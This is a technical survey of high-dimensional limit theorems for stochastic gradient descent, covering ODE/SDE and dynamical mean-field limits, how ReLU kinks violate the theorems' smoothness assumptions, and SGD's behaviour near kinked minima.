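Ben Arous and colleagues trained two ReLU neurons, with trainable output weights and weight decay, to separate two Gaussian clusters. When the input dimension d goes to infinity and then the cluster noise goes to zero, half of all random starts give both output weights the same sign and lead to a classifier that gets half of the data wrong. These bad classifiers form an unstable arc of fixed points. The noise that remains in the limit pushes the network in a single direction and can't move it to the good classifiers on this timescale.

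A network with four neurons has a 29/32 probability of a bad outcome on an XOR-type problem, in which each class consists of two clusters on opposite sides of the origin. Success requires two positive and two negative output weights, which has probability 6/16. The two neurons with the same sign must then turn to opposite clusters, which has probability 1/4 for both pairs together. Simulations in dimension 250 were consistent with both predictions.

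### Targets that hide from a random start

*Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks* (Rangriz, 2025) applies the same theorem to a nonlinear neuron φ(w·x) that learns from the labels of a target neuron φ(w*·x). The difficulty depends on the information exponent, which is the lowest degree that appears when we expand φ in the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. A linear neuron has exponent 1, and its overlap m leaves zero at once because dm/dt = 1 − m.

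Rangriz focuses on exponents above 2. For these exponents, the limiting equation at η = 1/d keeps m at zero while r² evolves, if training starts from a random point. The rescaled overlap √d m follows an SDE. If r² starts at a suitable fixed point, this SDE describes an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process pulled towards zero. The result requires a bounded activation, because r² can diverge with an unbounded one such as φ(z) = z³ − 3z.

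Rangriz concludes that the deterministic limit fails to capture how SGD recovers w*. The limit gives the right value of m to leading order, since an overlap of order 1/√d goes to zero, but it can't describe the search phase, which takes up almost all of the training for such targets. According to earlier work cited in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026), SGD with fresh data needs about d^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors, for an exponent k of at least 2. For k = 3 and d = 1,000, that is roughly a million examples instead of a few thousand.

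### Scaling the width along with the dimension

In 1995 the physicists David Saad and Sara Solla derived such equations for two-layer networks with a fixed number of neurons. In their setup, a teacher network produces the labels and a student network learns from them. The summary statistics are the overlaps between the weight vectors of all pairs of neurons.

In *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks*, Veiga, Stephan and colleagues (2022) let the width N and the learning rate η vary as powers of d. They use the mean-field factor 1/N and divide each w·x by √d. One step then changes the overlap between two student neurons by a learning term of order η/(Nd) and a noise term of order η²/(N²d). The learning term is the change predicted by gradient flow, and the noise term again comes from the squared length of the step. The ratio of the noise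 term to the learning term is of order η/N, which plays the same role as c in the one-neuron example.

| η/N as d grows | Examples per unit of time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to zero | dN/η | The noise term vanishes, and SGD can reach zero excess error even with noisy labels |
| Stays constant | d | The error levels off in proportion to ηΔ |
| Grows more slowly than √d | d(N/η)² | Noise dominates, and the overlaps with the teacher stay at their initial values |
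| Grows faster than √d | – | The theorem guarantees no deterministic limit |

When the input dimension is fixed, η/N also determines whether noise persists in a wide network, but in that case the noise makes the output random. When the input dimension d grows too, the noise is spread over d directions. Its effect on any one overlap averages out, and the noise causes only a predictable loss of accuracy.

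The regime in the first row requires more training examples. Veiga and colleagues simulated a student with 8 neurons and a teacher with 4, for d = 1,000 and a noise variance Δ of 0.001, and found that the final error was proportional to the learning rate. Reducing η from order 1 to order 1/√d therefore lowers the final error about 32-fold, but each unit of training time then takes about 32 times as many examples. They advise staying as close to the constant-ratio line as the desired accuracy allows.

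Their theorem bounds the average error of the equations by a constant times log(N)√h, where h is the time represented by one step. The bound therefore depends very weakly on the width. But the theorem requires the right-hand side of the equations to be Lipschitz, and for ReLU that condition fails where two neurons point in the same direction.

A network with N neurons has about N² overlaps, so if N grows in proportion to d, the summary statistics become as numerous as the weights. Zhou and colleagues study this case for a student and a teacher of equal width, with an output scaled by 1/√N and a vanishing learning rate, which removes the noise term. Early in training, the student learns only the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher, and two collective variables describe its progress. Later, individual student neurons align with individual teacher neurons, and no small closed set of equations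 is known for this phase. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the alignment takes about N^s/(log N)^(s−2) steps, where s is the lowest degree above 2 in the Hermite expansion of the activation. For s = 3, this requires more examples than the network has weights. The estimate relies on a Gaussian assumption about the overlaps and has not been fully proved.

### The weights that carry no signal

When a target depends on only a few directions, most of a neuron's weights lie in the other directions. In the one-neuron example, the single number r² describes these weights completely. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Demir and Doğan, 2026) shows that one number per neuron is not enough when N grows in proportion to d.

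The first layer can be split into a part aligned with the teacher and an orthogonal part. One step moves the orthogonal part of neuron i by −(η/N)bᵢx′, where x′ is the irrelevant part of the input and bᵢ combines the network's error with the neuron's output weight and slope. The direction x′ is completely random, but all neurons share it, and their coefficients bᵢ are correlated because they depend on the same error and the same relevant part of the input. Over many steps, the neurons' orthogonal parts therefore become correlated.

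The correlation appears in the eigenvalues of the N × N matrix of overlaps between the orthogonal parts. At the start of training with N = d = 1,000, almost all eigenvalues lay below 4. After 2,000 steps, the largest was 63.3 ± 1.6 over five runs. Per neuron, this "spike" is about 5.5% of the average variance of the orthogonal part, but about 40% of the average variance of the part that carries the signal. Halving d and N together roughly halved the largest eigenvalue, so the spike's share per neuron does not shrink in larger networks.

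The spike affects the test error because errors shared across neurons, like shared noise, don't cancel in the average over neurons. Demir and Doğan approximate the orthogonal parts by an isotropic background plus the spikes. They then split the test error into a bias, the variance due to the background, and a nonnegative variance due to the spikes, which they call variance inflation.

One experiment tested whether training the orthogonal directions is harmful by freezing them at their initial values and training everything else. With d = N = 300 and ReLU neurons, the frozen version reached a lower test error than SGD. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the spikes, because freezing also stopped the orthogonal parts from growing in length. The method is impractical for training, since it requires knowing the teacher's directions.

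Demir and Doğan also prove that, for smooth activations with bounded derivatives, replacing the updates of the orthogonal part with Gaussian ones of the same mean and covariance does not change the test error in the limit. This is further evidence that, with fresh data, only the first two moments of a step matter in high dimensions.

### When the statistics do not close

So far every input direction had the same variance. Suppose instead that the inputs of the linear neuron have covariance matrix K. The drift of |v|² then contains v·Kv, the drift of v·Kv contains v·K²v, and so on, so no finite list of statistics is closed for general K. Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi (2026), in *Exact Dynamics of Multi-class Stochastic Gradient Descent*, follow each eigenvector of K separately. For the linear neuron with η = c/d, let sⱼ be the squared component of v along eigenvector j, and κⱼ the eigenvalue.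 Then

dsⱼ/dt = −2κⱼsⱼ + (c/d)κⱼ(∑ᵢ κᵢsᵢ + Δ).

This is a system of d equations, coupled only through the loss. It is large but deterministic, so solving it once numerically replaces averaging over many training runs. Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi prove that a similar system describes SGD on data from several Gaussian classes, provided the classes' covariance matrices all have the same eigenvectors. The number of classes may grow as fast as log d.

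Diagonal linear networks need a similarly detailed description. They predict (1/√d) ∑ⱼ aⱼbⱼxⱼ with trainable a and b, so the output is linear in the input but not in the weights. In *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026), García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues compare SGD on fresh Gaussian data with an SDE at the critical step size. Over a fixed time span, the loss and average curvature under the two processes differ by at most Cd^(−ε), for any ε below ½, with probability quickly approaching 1 as d grows. Both processes also approach the same deterministic curve, which comes from a partial integro-differential equation. In simulations with d = 1,000, the SDE remained accurate at learning rates above the threshold for convergence.

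In a variant of the network that uses aⱼ² − bⱼ² and starts with all weights equal to 1, the loss of the SDE provably decays exponentially for small enough c, with probability as close to 1 as desired. This result doesn't automatically extend to SGD, because the comparison between the SDE and SGD covers only a fixed span of time.

### Reusing the data: dynamical mean-field theory

In practice, SGD usually draws repeatedly from a fixed set of n examples. The weights then depend on inputs that SGD will use again, so m and r² no longer determine the training loss. Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), which physicists developed for disordered magnetic materials, handles this case when n and d grow in proportion.

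A slight increase in one weight shifts the network's predictions on all n training examples. These shifts change the later errors, which change the later gradients, including the gradient of that same weight. Each of the n effects on that gradient is tiny, but they all act in the same direction, so together they are of order one. The weight therefore responds to its own past values. The influence of all the other weights is Gaussian because it is a sum of many small, almost independent terms.

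Leaving out terms for the target and for any penalty, a typical weight θ follows

dθ/dt = G(t) − Γ(t)θ(t) − ∫₀ᵗ A(t, s) θ(s) ds.

Here G is the Gaussian influence of the other weights, Γ is the average curvature of the loss, and the memory kernel A gives the strength of the response at time t to the weight's value at time s. G, Γ and A depend on the distribution of the network's predictions on the training examples, which itself depends on the distribution of θ. As with a McKean–Vlasov equation, successive guesses can lead to a consistent solution.

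*High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) proves that such a system describes the first-order SDE in the limit, for networks with a fixed number of neurons and smooth loss gradients. The data must have independent entries but don't have to be Gaussian. For nonlinear models, the proof covers only a limited time span, which shrinks as η/B grows.

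For linear regression the system reduces to one equation for the mean squared training error ℓ(t). At η = c/d and B = 1 it is

ℓ(t) = ℓ₀(t) + c ∫₀ᵗ H(t − s) ℓ(s) ds,

where ℓ₀ is the error under gradient flow. The noise at time s is proportional to the error at that time, and H describes how its effect fades. H(t) is the average of κ²e^(−2κt) over the eigenvalues κ of the data's covariance matrix. Their mean is 1, so the integral of H over all times is ½. If n is larger than d and the labels are noisy, the error therefore stays bounded only for c below 2, as with fresh data, and it ends at 1/(1 − c/2) times its value under gradient flow. At c = 1 the noise doubles it.

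### Do SGD and the SDE have the same limit?

Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, prove DMFT limits for both SGD and the SDE over any fixed number of epochs. The two systems differ in one place. With a batch of one and time measured in epochs, the prediction ξ on a typical training example follows

ξ(t) = F(t) − c ∫₀ᵗ D(t, s) g(ξ(s)) dz(s).

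The Gaussian process F represents the prediction on an example that SGD has never used, g is the slope of the loss, and D(t, s) is the part of a change made at time s that remains at time t. For SGD, z counts how many times the example has been drawn and is a Poisson process with an average of one draw per epoch. For the SDE, z(t) is t + W(t), which has the same mean and variance.

SGD leaves some examples unused in the first epoch, whereas the SDE uses all of them a little. In the SDE, z plays the role of the number of times an example has been drawn, and by the end of the epoch it is negative for 16% of the examples. These differences disappear in the limit only in special cases.

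| Setting | Does gradient flow have the same limit as SGD? | Does the SDE? |
|---|---|---|
| η much smaller than 1/d | Yes | Yes |
| η = c/d, far more examples than steps | No | Yes |
| η = c/d, reused data, linear regression | No | Yes, for training and test error |
| η = c/d, reused data, nonlinear model | No | No |

Linear regression is special because its training and test errors depend only on the mean and covariance of z. Even there, the distribution of errors on individual training examples differs between SGD and the SDE. In simulations of non-convex problems, Fan and Wang found that SGD can reach local minima that generalise differently from those reached by the SDE or gradient flow. The DMFT equations predict these differences, so they are not due to chance.

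The size of the difference depends on η/B. Nishiyama and Imaizumi compared their equations for the SDE with SGD in logistic regression, with d = 1,024, n = 2,048 and a batch size of 10. The training and test errors, averaged over ten runs, agreed well at several learning rates, so an SDE with the wrong limit can still approximate SGD well.

SGD has the same limit for every batch size B that grows more slowly than n. If the learning rate η is constant and we measure time in epochs, the equations depend on η and B only through the ratio η/B. The linear scaling rule is therefore exact in this limit, even for nonlinear models where the SDE is not exact.

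Reusing data also changes which targets SGD can learn. With fresh data and an information exponent of 2 or more, the overlap stays at zero for any number of steps proportional to d. Fan and Wang show that the overlap can leave zero in that many steps if SGD draws from a fixed data set. The first time SGD uses an example, the prediction on it shifts by an amount that depends on the label y. The second time, the gradient depends on the shifted prediction, so it contains higher powers of y. These powers can be correlated with the input along a direction where y is not. For instance, if z = w*·x and y = z³ − 3z, the average of zy is 0 but the average of zy³ is 324. The theorem does not cover this example, because it excludes labels that grow this fast.

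The relevant quantity is now the generative exponent, which equals 1 if knowing y changes the expected value of z. If it equals 1 and the learning neuron has a suitable activation, the overlap becomes nonzero within any fixed fraction of the first epoch. After a tenth of an epoch, SGD has used only about 0.5% of the examples more than once, but in the limit this reuse is enough to make the overlap nonzero.

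## Which assumptions ReLU violates, and when averaging repairs them

Most of the limit theorems so far assume a smooth activation, but many of the accompanying experiments use ReLU. Whether this matters depends on which function has to be smooth. Even with ReLU, the expected loss over continuously distributed inputs is smooth at almost all weights, and the output of a very wide network is nearly smooth. But the gradient for a single training example is not smooth, and several theorems impose their conditions on that gradient.

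### Where the kinks lie

For a neuron with weights w and a training input x, the kink lies where w·x = 0, which is a hyperplane through the origin of the neuron's weight space. The neuron is active on the side where w·x is positive. For the two-layer network with squared loss, the example's gradient with respect to w is

- −(a/N)(y − f(x)) x on the active side;
- 0 on the inactive side.

At the hyperplane w·x = 0, the gradient with respect to the input weights w jumps by (|a|/N) |y − f(x)| |x|. The jump is proportional to the error, so the loss has no kink for an example that the network fits exactly. The gradient with respect to the output weight a does not jump, because it is proportional to max(0, w·x).

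A data set of n inputs produces n hyperplanes, which cut the weight space into cells. Throughout a cell, the same inputs activate the neuron, and its output on each of them is linear in w. Two-dimensional inputs give 2n cells, while 100 inputs in general position in ten dimensions give about 4 trillion.

The hyperplanes have no volume, so a random w almost never lies on one. Training can still cross them, and rounding can make w·x exactly zero. Although the slope that software assigns to ReLU at zero should hardly matter in theory, *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021) reports that the choice affected test accuracy in every experiment at 32-bit precision, apparently because it made training chaotic. A slope of zero, the usual choice, was the most robust.

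### The hypotheses that fail

The table lists the conditions that ReLU violates on a finite data set, and whether continuously distributed inputs would restore them.

| Theorem | Condition | Do continuous inputs restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, orders 1 and 2 | Each example's loss is continuously differentiable, with a Lipschitz gradient | No, because it concerns single examples |
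| Li and colleagues, order 2 | L has two continuous derivatives and four weak ones | Partly: two derivatives away from w = 0, but not always four |
| Li, Malladi and Arora, SVAG | Each example's gradient is Lipschitz; L and √Σ are infinitely differentiable | No |
| De Bortoli and colleagues | For every input, the neuron's output has three derivatives in its weights, and all of these are bounded | No, because it concerns single inputs |
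| Gess, Gvalani and Konarovskyi | The average velocity v and the noise ξ are Lipschitz in the weights and in the distribution of neurons | For v, away from w = 0; for ξ, no |

ReLU violates the first condition in the table, even though it is differentiable almost everywhere. The condition has to hold "almost surely", which allows it to fail for a set of examples with probability zero, but not at a set of weights with volume zero. With ReLU, almost every example has a kink somewhere in weight space.

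Li, Malladi and Arora acknowledge that deep learning losses often violate the Lipschitz condition, citing normalisation layers, which can make derivatives unbounded. They note that the condition holds again if the weights stay away from zero and infinity. This does not help with ReLU, because the hyperplanes where ReLU has its kinks contain points at every distance from the origin. Mollification relaxes only the requirement of infinite differentiability.

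Gess, Gvalani and Konarovskyi note that ReLU is common in practice, but their comparison with SGD excludes it. The same gap appears in a newer paper, *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026), which starts from a theorem for bounded, smooth neurons and notes that ReLU neurons are neither.

### The second-order correction at a kink

The first-order SDE contains no second derivatives, so we can write it down for ReLU, although its coefficients may jump. The drift correction in the second-order SDE, −(η/4)∇|∇L|², contains the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.

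A network with one weight w and output max(0, w), trained on a single example with label 1, has the loss L = ½(1 − max(0, w))². The slope of L is 0 for negative w and w − 1 for positive w, so the squared slope jumps from 0 to 1 at w = 0. The corrected loss L + (η/4)|L′|² therefore has a vertical step of height η/4 there, which no finite drift can represent. Assigning a finite value to the second derivative of L at w = 0 makes the drift formula computable, but removes the step from the equation.

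The derivation of the correction also fails. It assumes that the drift changes by only O(η) during one step, but if the path crosses a kink, the drift changes by an amount that does not shrink with η.

### Averaging over the data

Suppose the entries of x are independent standard Gaussians. Then w·x is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation |w|, and the average output of the neuron is

E[max(0, w·x)] = |w| ∫₀^∞ z e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = |w|/√(2π).

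Each input gives a function with a kink along its own hyperplane, but the average over inputs has a kink only at w = 0, where all the hyperplanes meet. Everywhere else, the gradient of the average is w/(√(2π)|w|), which varies smoothly with w. With a single input variable and no bias, every hyperplane is the point w = 0, so averaging does not remove the kink.

The same mechanism works for other distributions with a density. *Existence, uniqueness, and convergence rates for gradient flows* (2021) writes the gradient of the expected loss with respect to a neuron's weights w as an integral over the inputs that activate the neuron. A small change in w moves the boundary of this region, and only the inputs between the old and new boundaries enter or leave it. According to *Convergence analysis for gradient flows in the training of artificial neural networks* (2021), the probability of such inputs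 goes to zero with the size of the change, unless the neuron's weights and bias are all zero. For Gaussian inputs without a bias, this probability is α/π, where α is the angle between the old and new w. *A proof of convergence for the gradient descent optimization method* (2021) shows that the expected loss is twice continuously differentiable on an open set containing almost all weights.

How smooth the expected loss becomes also depends on the target. Suppose a single neuron max(0, w·x) learns from the labels max(0, w*·x). *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network* (2017) gives the gradient of the expected loss for Gaussian inputs in closed form. For the squared loss with a factor of ½, it is

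∇L = ½(w − w*) + (1/2π)(αw* − |w*| sin α · w/|w|),

where α is now the angle between w and w*. Away from w = 0, this loss has two continuous derivatives. The third one jumps where w points in the same direction as w* or in the opposite one, because there the kinks of the neuron and the target coincide. Even Gaussian inputs thus fail to provide the infinitely differentiable loss that the SVAG theorem assumes, or the fourth derivative that the second-order theorem needs. Unfortunately, one of these directions is the one that training is supposed to find.

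Averaging over inputs also turns ReLU's kinks into curvature. For a fixed input x, max(0, w·x) is linear in w on either side of its kink, so it has no curvature there. Its average over standard Gaussian inputs is |w|/√(2π), which has a curvature of 1/(√(2π)|w|) in every direction perpendicular to w. All of this curvature comes from inputs for which the neuron switches on or off as w changes, so software that computes second derivatives one example at a time misses it.

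In the problem with the target w*, averaging the examples' second derivatives gives a curvature of ½ in every direction. In directions perpendicular to both w and w*, the true value is

½ − |w*| sin α/(2π|w|).

If w and w* have equal length and are at right angles, this is 0.34. If they are still at right angles but w is a tenth as long as w*, it is −1.09, so the software's answer has the wrong sign. A second-order SDE for ReLU has to use the Hessian of the expected loss rather than the average of the Hessians of individual examples.

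### Averaging over the neurons

For a fixed input x, suppose that the weighted sums zᵢ = wᵢ·x, or preactivations, of all N neurons have a density p and that a training step shifts all of them by s. The average of max(0, z + s) over the neurons is then a smooth function F(s). *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) points out that its second derivative F″(s) is p(−s), the density of neurons at the kink, although the second derivative for each neuron is zero almost everywhere.

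For standard normal preactivations, p(0) is about 0.40. If one step changes each preactivation by 0.01, about 0.4% of the neurons cross zero, or 40 in 10,000. If all the changes are increases, the average of max(0, z) rises by about 0.005, since half the neurons are active. Ignoring the neurons that cross would change this rise by about 0.00002, or 0.4%.

The sum looks smooth within a single step only if many neurons cross. With 10,000 neurons the number is typically 40 ± 6, but with 100 neurons it is usually zero and occasionally one. The number of crossings depends on the scaling of the network and the learning rate:

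| Scaling | Change in a preactivation per step | Neurons that cross per step |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field, constant η | Order 1/N | Order 1 |
| Mean-field, η proportional to N | Order 1 | Order N |
| Kernel, constant η | Order 1/√N | Order √N |

In the mean-field scaling with constant η, widening the network does not increase the number of crossings per step. Each crossing changes the output by only about 1/N², so the total effect over N steps is of order 1/N.

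Simulations by Demir and Doğan give some support for treating ReLU's kink as harmless. Their theory requires a smooth activation, and one of their results also requires an odd one. ReLU is neither, but in their simulations with ReLU neurons, the simplified dynamics closely tracked SGD. They take this as a sign that smoothness is a technical requirement of the proof, but they do not prove the ReLU case.

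Averaging over neurons does not smooth the equation of motion of an individual neuron, however. For a finite data set, the velocity of a neuron at w is

v(w) = (1/n) ∑ₖ (yₖ − f(xₖ)) a φ′(w·xₖ) xₖ.

A large width makes the errors yₖ − f(xₖ) change smoothly over time, but v, as a function of w, still jumps at each of the n hyperplanes. Infinite width alone is therefore not enough for the theorems of De Bortoli and colleagues or of Gess, Gvalani and Konarovskyi to apply to ReLU.

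### What averaging leaves unrepaired

A finite data set of n examples drawn from a continuous distribution still produces n hyperplanes where the full gradient jumps, but each jump is only of order 1/n, so the loss looks smooth at large scales. With 60,000 Gaussian inputs, turning w by an angle of 0.01 switches the ReLU on or off for about 190 examples. Turning it by 0.00001 usually switches none, so at that scale the loss consists of smooth pieces with kinks between them. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (2020) avoids the problem by assuming that the inputs have a bounded density. Adding small random perturbations to the training inputs would produce such a density, but it would also slightly change the loss.

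**The point w = 0.** In the single-neuron formula, the gradient approaches −½w* as w shrinks to zero along the direction of w*, but it approaches zero when w comes from the opposite direction. Because these limits differ, no choice of value at w = 0 makes the gradient continuous there.

The starting weights in the same 2020 paper are chosen so that the neurons never reach this point. This is possible for gradient flow because doubling w has the same effect on a ReLU neuron's output as doubling a, which keeps |w|² − a² constant during training. A neuron that starts with |w| larger than |a| therefore never reaches w = 0. Discrete SGD steps preserve this quantity only approximately, and the argument does not apply if the output weights are fixed.

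The point is also a problem for theorems that impose their conditions on averages from the start. Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi allow kinks in the loss and require only that certain Gaussian averages of its derivatives be Lipschitz in the mean and covariance of the preactivations. For ReLU, the averaged second derivative at mean zero and variance B is 1/√(2πB), which grows without limit as B goes to zero. They also give a weaker condition, under which their equations have a unique solution only locally.

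**Individual sample gradients.** SGD never sees the expected loss, only batches. Suppose for simplicity that the inputs are Gaussian with d entries, a = 1, and the error has the same value e for every example. Ignoring the factor 1/N, the gradients at w and w′ differ only for the fraction α/π of examples that switch, where α is the angle between w and w′. The root-mean-square difference is

|e| √(dα/π).

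Making the angle 100 times smaller makes this difference only 10 times smaller, not 100 times smaller as it would be for a Lipschitz function. Gess, Gvalani and Konarovskyi also measure changes in the noise ξ as a mean square over the examples, so their condition on ξ fails at every w, even though the average velocity is smooth away from w = 0.

The covariance of the noise at a single w behaves much better. In this example it is

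Σ(w) = e² (½I − wwᵀ/(2π|w|²)),

where I is the identity matrix. This is smooth and positive definite away from w = 0, and so is its square root. For ReLU with Gaussian inputs, the usual SDE can thus have smooth coefficients where an equation for many neurons with shared noise does not. The proof of Li and colleagues would still need a change, since it derives the regularity of √Σ from the Lipschitz condition on sample gradients.

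### Does ReLU rule out stability bounds?

A training method is stable if a small change in the starting weights or the data has only a small effect on the result. Many stability proofs assume a Lipschitz gradient. For example, *Stability and Generalization of Hypergraph Collaborative Networks* (2023) requires an activation with a Lipschitz slope, notes that ReLU doesn't have one, and suggests a rounded ReLU instead. *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (Katende, 2025) argues that such assumptions cannot hold uniformly for ReLU networks.

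Katende's counterexample is a network max(0, wx + b) with a single training example (x, y), where x and y are nonzero. Let x = y = 1 and compare the weights (ε, ε) with (−ε, −ε). The gradient is close to (−1, −1) at the first point and zero at the second. The difference between the gradients divided by the distance between the points is (1 − 2ε)/(2ε), which is 49 for ε = 0.01 and 499 for ε = 0.001. This ratio grows without bound as ε approaches zero, so the gradient is not Lipschitz. Katende also proves that rounding the kink gives no uniform bound, because the Lipschitz constant of the rounded loss goes to infinity as the rounding becomes sharper.

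The theorem is correct, and it invalidates any proof that uses one Lipschitz constant for all the weights of a ReLU network on a finite data set. But Katende goes too far in claiming that crossing a kink always produces a jump of order one in larger networks. The jump is proportional to the example's error and can be close to zero late in training.

The argument is also about the worst case. If a parabola replaces ReLU between −ε and ε, the second derivative there is 1/(2ε), which diverges as ε shrinks. But only about 0.8ε of standard normal preactivations fall in this interval, so the average second derivative stays near 0.4. Away from w = 0, the expected loss over Gaussian inputs can therefore have a Hessian that stays bounded however small ε is.

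Katende proposes to replace the Lipschitz condition with a bound on the generalized Jacobian of the update θ − η∇L(θ), a set of matrices built from the limits of nearby derivatives. Katende concedes that ReLU networks satisfy this condition only in regions that stay a positive distance away from the kinks, where ordinary derivatives would suffice. If the bound is below 1, trajectories that stay in such a region approach each other, but the bound is never below 1 in Katende's example. On the inactive side the weights do not move, and on the active side they move only along (x, 1), so a difference in the perpendicular direction never shrinks.

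Katende does not conclude that ReLU networks are unstable in practice, and other proof methods remain available. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) notes that earlier stability analyses with the best rates depended on smooth activations, and derives rates for deep ReLU classifiers. It also cites a bound on the excess error of shallow ReLU networks that falls like 1/n, up to logarithmic factors.

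## What SGD does close to a kink

A kink in the loss matters most when training settles on it. Suppose the slope of the loss is −g just to the left of a minimum and +g just to the right. The gradient then stays the same size however close the weight gets to the minimum, whereas near a smooth minimum it shrinks to zero. This changes how far SGD strays from the minimum and over how many steps its noise can average out.

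### The spread compared with the step length

Let σ be the standard deviation of the gradient noise. Over n steps, the noise alone moves the weight by about ησ√n.

In a smooth minimum with curvature h, the long-run spread is about σ√(η/h), as in the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, and the effect of a disturbance fades after about 1/(ηh) steps. Each step is about ησ long, so with h = 1 the spread is about 10 step lengths at η = 0.01 and 100 at η = 0.0001. As η shrinks, the weight's position becomes a sum of more small pushes, so its distribution approaches a Gaussian by the central limit theorem.

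Close to the kink, each step moves the weight inwards by ηg on average, whatever its distance from the kink. Over n steps, the noise moves the weight by about ησ√n and the pull moves it by ηgn, so the noise dominates for only about (σ/g)² steps, a number that does not depend on the learning rate. The spread of the weight is about ησ²/g, which is about one step at every learning rate if σ and g are of similar size. Lowering η shrinks the steps and the spread in proportion but does not average over more steps, so the distribution of the weight still depends on the details of individual steps. Brownian motion becomes a reasonable model again only if σ is much larger than g, because many steps then contribute.

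Law, Walton and Yang (2022) prove bounds with this scaling in *Exponential Concentration in Stochastic Approximation*. The bounds require that whenever the loss exceeds its minimum by more than a certain multiple of η, a step lowers it by at least another multiple of η on average. They also require the change in one step to be at most η times a random variable with exponential tails. At a constant learning rate, the excess loss is then of order η in the long run, and the probability that it exceeds z is at most a constant times e^(−Jz/η), for some positive J. For a convex loss, the first requirement amounts to a V shape in every direction. A constraint has a similar effect if it stops the weight where the gradient is not zero.

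The short memory at a kink also speeds up optimization. After η is halved, SGD needs only a fixed number of further steps to halve the error, whereas near a smooth minimum it needs about 1/η steps to settle. By lowering η in stages, Law and colleagues reach an error of ε in about log(1/ε) steps, up to smaller logarithmic factors.

### Do ReLU networks have minima at kinks?

With the hinge loss, minima usually lie on kinks. This loss is zero for an example that the network classifies correctly by a sufficient margin, and otherwise grows linearly. *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* (2017) shows that, inside each cell between the kinks, the loss is linear in each weight when the others are fixed. Such a function cannot have a minimum inside a cell unless it is constant there. For many fully connected networks, every minimum with a nonzero loss therefore lies on a kink.

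Squared loss does allow smooth minima. *Efficiently testing local optimality and escaping saddles for ReLU networks* (2018) trained small networks on random data with squared loss in 280 runs and counted how often a neuron's preactivation ended within 0.00001 of zero. This happened surprisingly often, which suggests that many minima lie on kinks with squared loss too.

How much such a kink affects SGD depends on the kink's strength. Suppose a single example out of n produces it, so that g is about 1/n, while h and σ are about 1. Beyond a distance of g/h, the ordinary curvature pulls harder than the kink. The weight stays within this distance only if ησ²/g is smaller than g/h, so η must be below g²/(hσ²), or about 1/n². For 60,000 examples, this is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Practical learning rates are far larger, so SGD moves back and forth across the kink with no noticeable effect from it.

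The V shape matters when many examples share a kink. For instance, an absolute-value penalty on a weight adds the same kink at zero to every batch's loss. Kinks can also be strong when the data set is small, or when the network has one input variable and no bias, which puts every example's kink at w = 0.

### A walk on a lattice

A simple example has a single weight θ and a positive constant b. Half of the samples have the loss b|θ|, a quarter have bθ and a quarter have −bθ. The expected loss is ½b|θ|, which has slope b/2 for θ > 0 and −b/2 for θ < 0.

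The gradient of a single sample is always b or −b, so with a batch of one every step has length ηb. If θ starts at ηb/2, it can only visit the points ±ηb/2, ±3ηb/2, ±5ηb/2 and so on. When θ is positive, samples with loss b|θ| or bθ decrease it, so SGD moves towards zero with probability 0.75 and away from it with probability 0.25. The same probabilities hold when θ is negative. From ±ηb/2, a step towards zero crosses to the other side and leaves the distance from zero unchanged.

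In the long run, SGD must move outwards from any distance as often as it moves inwards from the next one. An outward move has probability 0.25 and an inward move 0.75, so SGD spends a third as much time at each distance as at the one before. The shares of time are 2/3, 2/9, 2/27 and so on, which gives a mean distance of exactly 1.0ηb.

For the SDE, the average gradient has size b/2 and the noise has variance b² − (b/2)² = ¾b². The equation is

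dθ = −(b/2) sign(θ) dt + (b/2)√(3η) dW.

The SDE's long-run density is proportional to e^(−4|θ|/(3ηb)), which gives a mean distance from the kink of 0.75ηb. The SDE therefore underestimates both the mean distance and the average excess loss by a quarter at every learning rate.

To find the cause, we can use the fact that the average of θ² no longer changes in the long run. One step with gradient u changes θ² by −2ηθu + η²u². The average of θu is (b/2)E|θ|, so

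E|θ| = ηE[u²]/b.

For SGD, E[u²] is b², the sum of the noise variance ¾b² and the squared average gradient ¼b². The SDE includes only the noise variance. It also omits the squared average gradient at a smooth minimum, but there the average gradient goes to zero along with the spread, so the omission becomes negligible. At a kink the average gradient does not shrink. The second-order SDE does not help, because its correction depends on how |∇L|² changes, and here |∇L|² is ¼b² on both sides of zero.

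The SDE's relative error grows with batch size. With a batch of B samples, the mean distance from zero is (¼ + 3/(4B))ηb for SGD and 3ηb/(4B) for the SDE. At B = 10 these are 0.325ηb and 0.075ηb. Full-batch gradient descent jumps back and forth across zero at a mean distance of ηb/4, while the SDE predicts that it comes to rest at zero.

The shape of the noise causes a separate error, in the tails. The table compares SGD at B = 1 with the SDE and with noisy gradient descent, which takes steps of the same length but uses Gaussian noise.

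| | SGD | Noisy gradient descent | SDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from zero | 1.0ηb | 1.0ηb | 0.75ηb |
| Factor by which the tail falls per distance of ηb | 3 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The error in the mean therefore comes from discretisation, and the error in the tail comes from replacing coin flips with Gaussian noise. The probability of being more than ten steps away is 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ for SGD and 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ for the SDE.

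The starting point has a permanent effect on SGD. The mean distance from zero is the same for any start that is not a whole number of steps from zero, but the set of possible positions depends on the start. If θ starts exactly at zero and the software assigns |θ| a slope of zero there, SGD is at exactly zero half of the time, and the mean distance drops to 0.75ηb. This matches the SDE's value only by coincidence, since the SDE spends no time at any single point.

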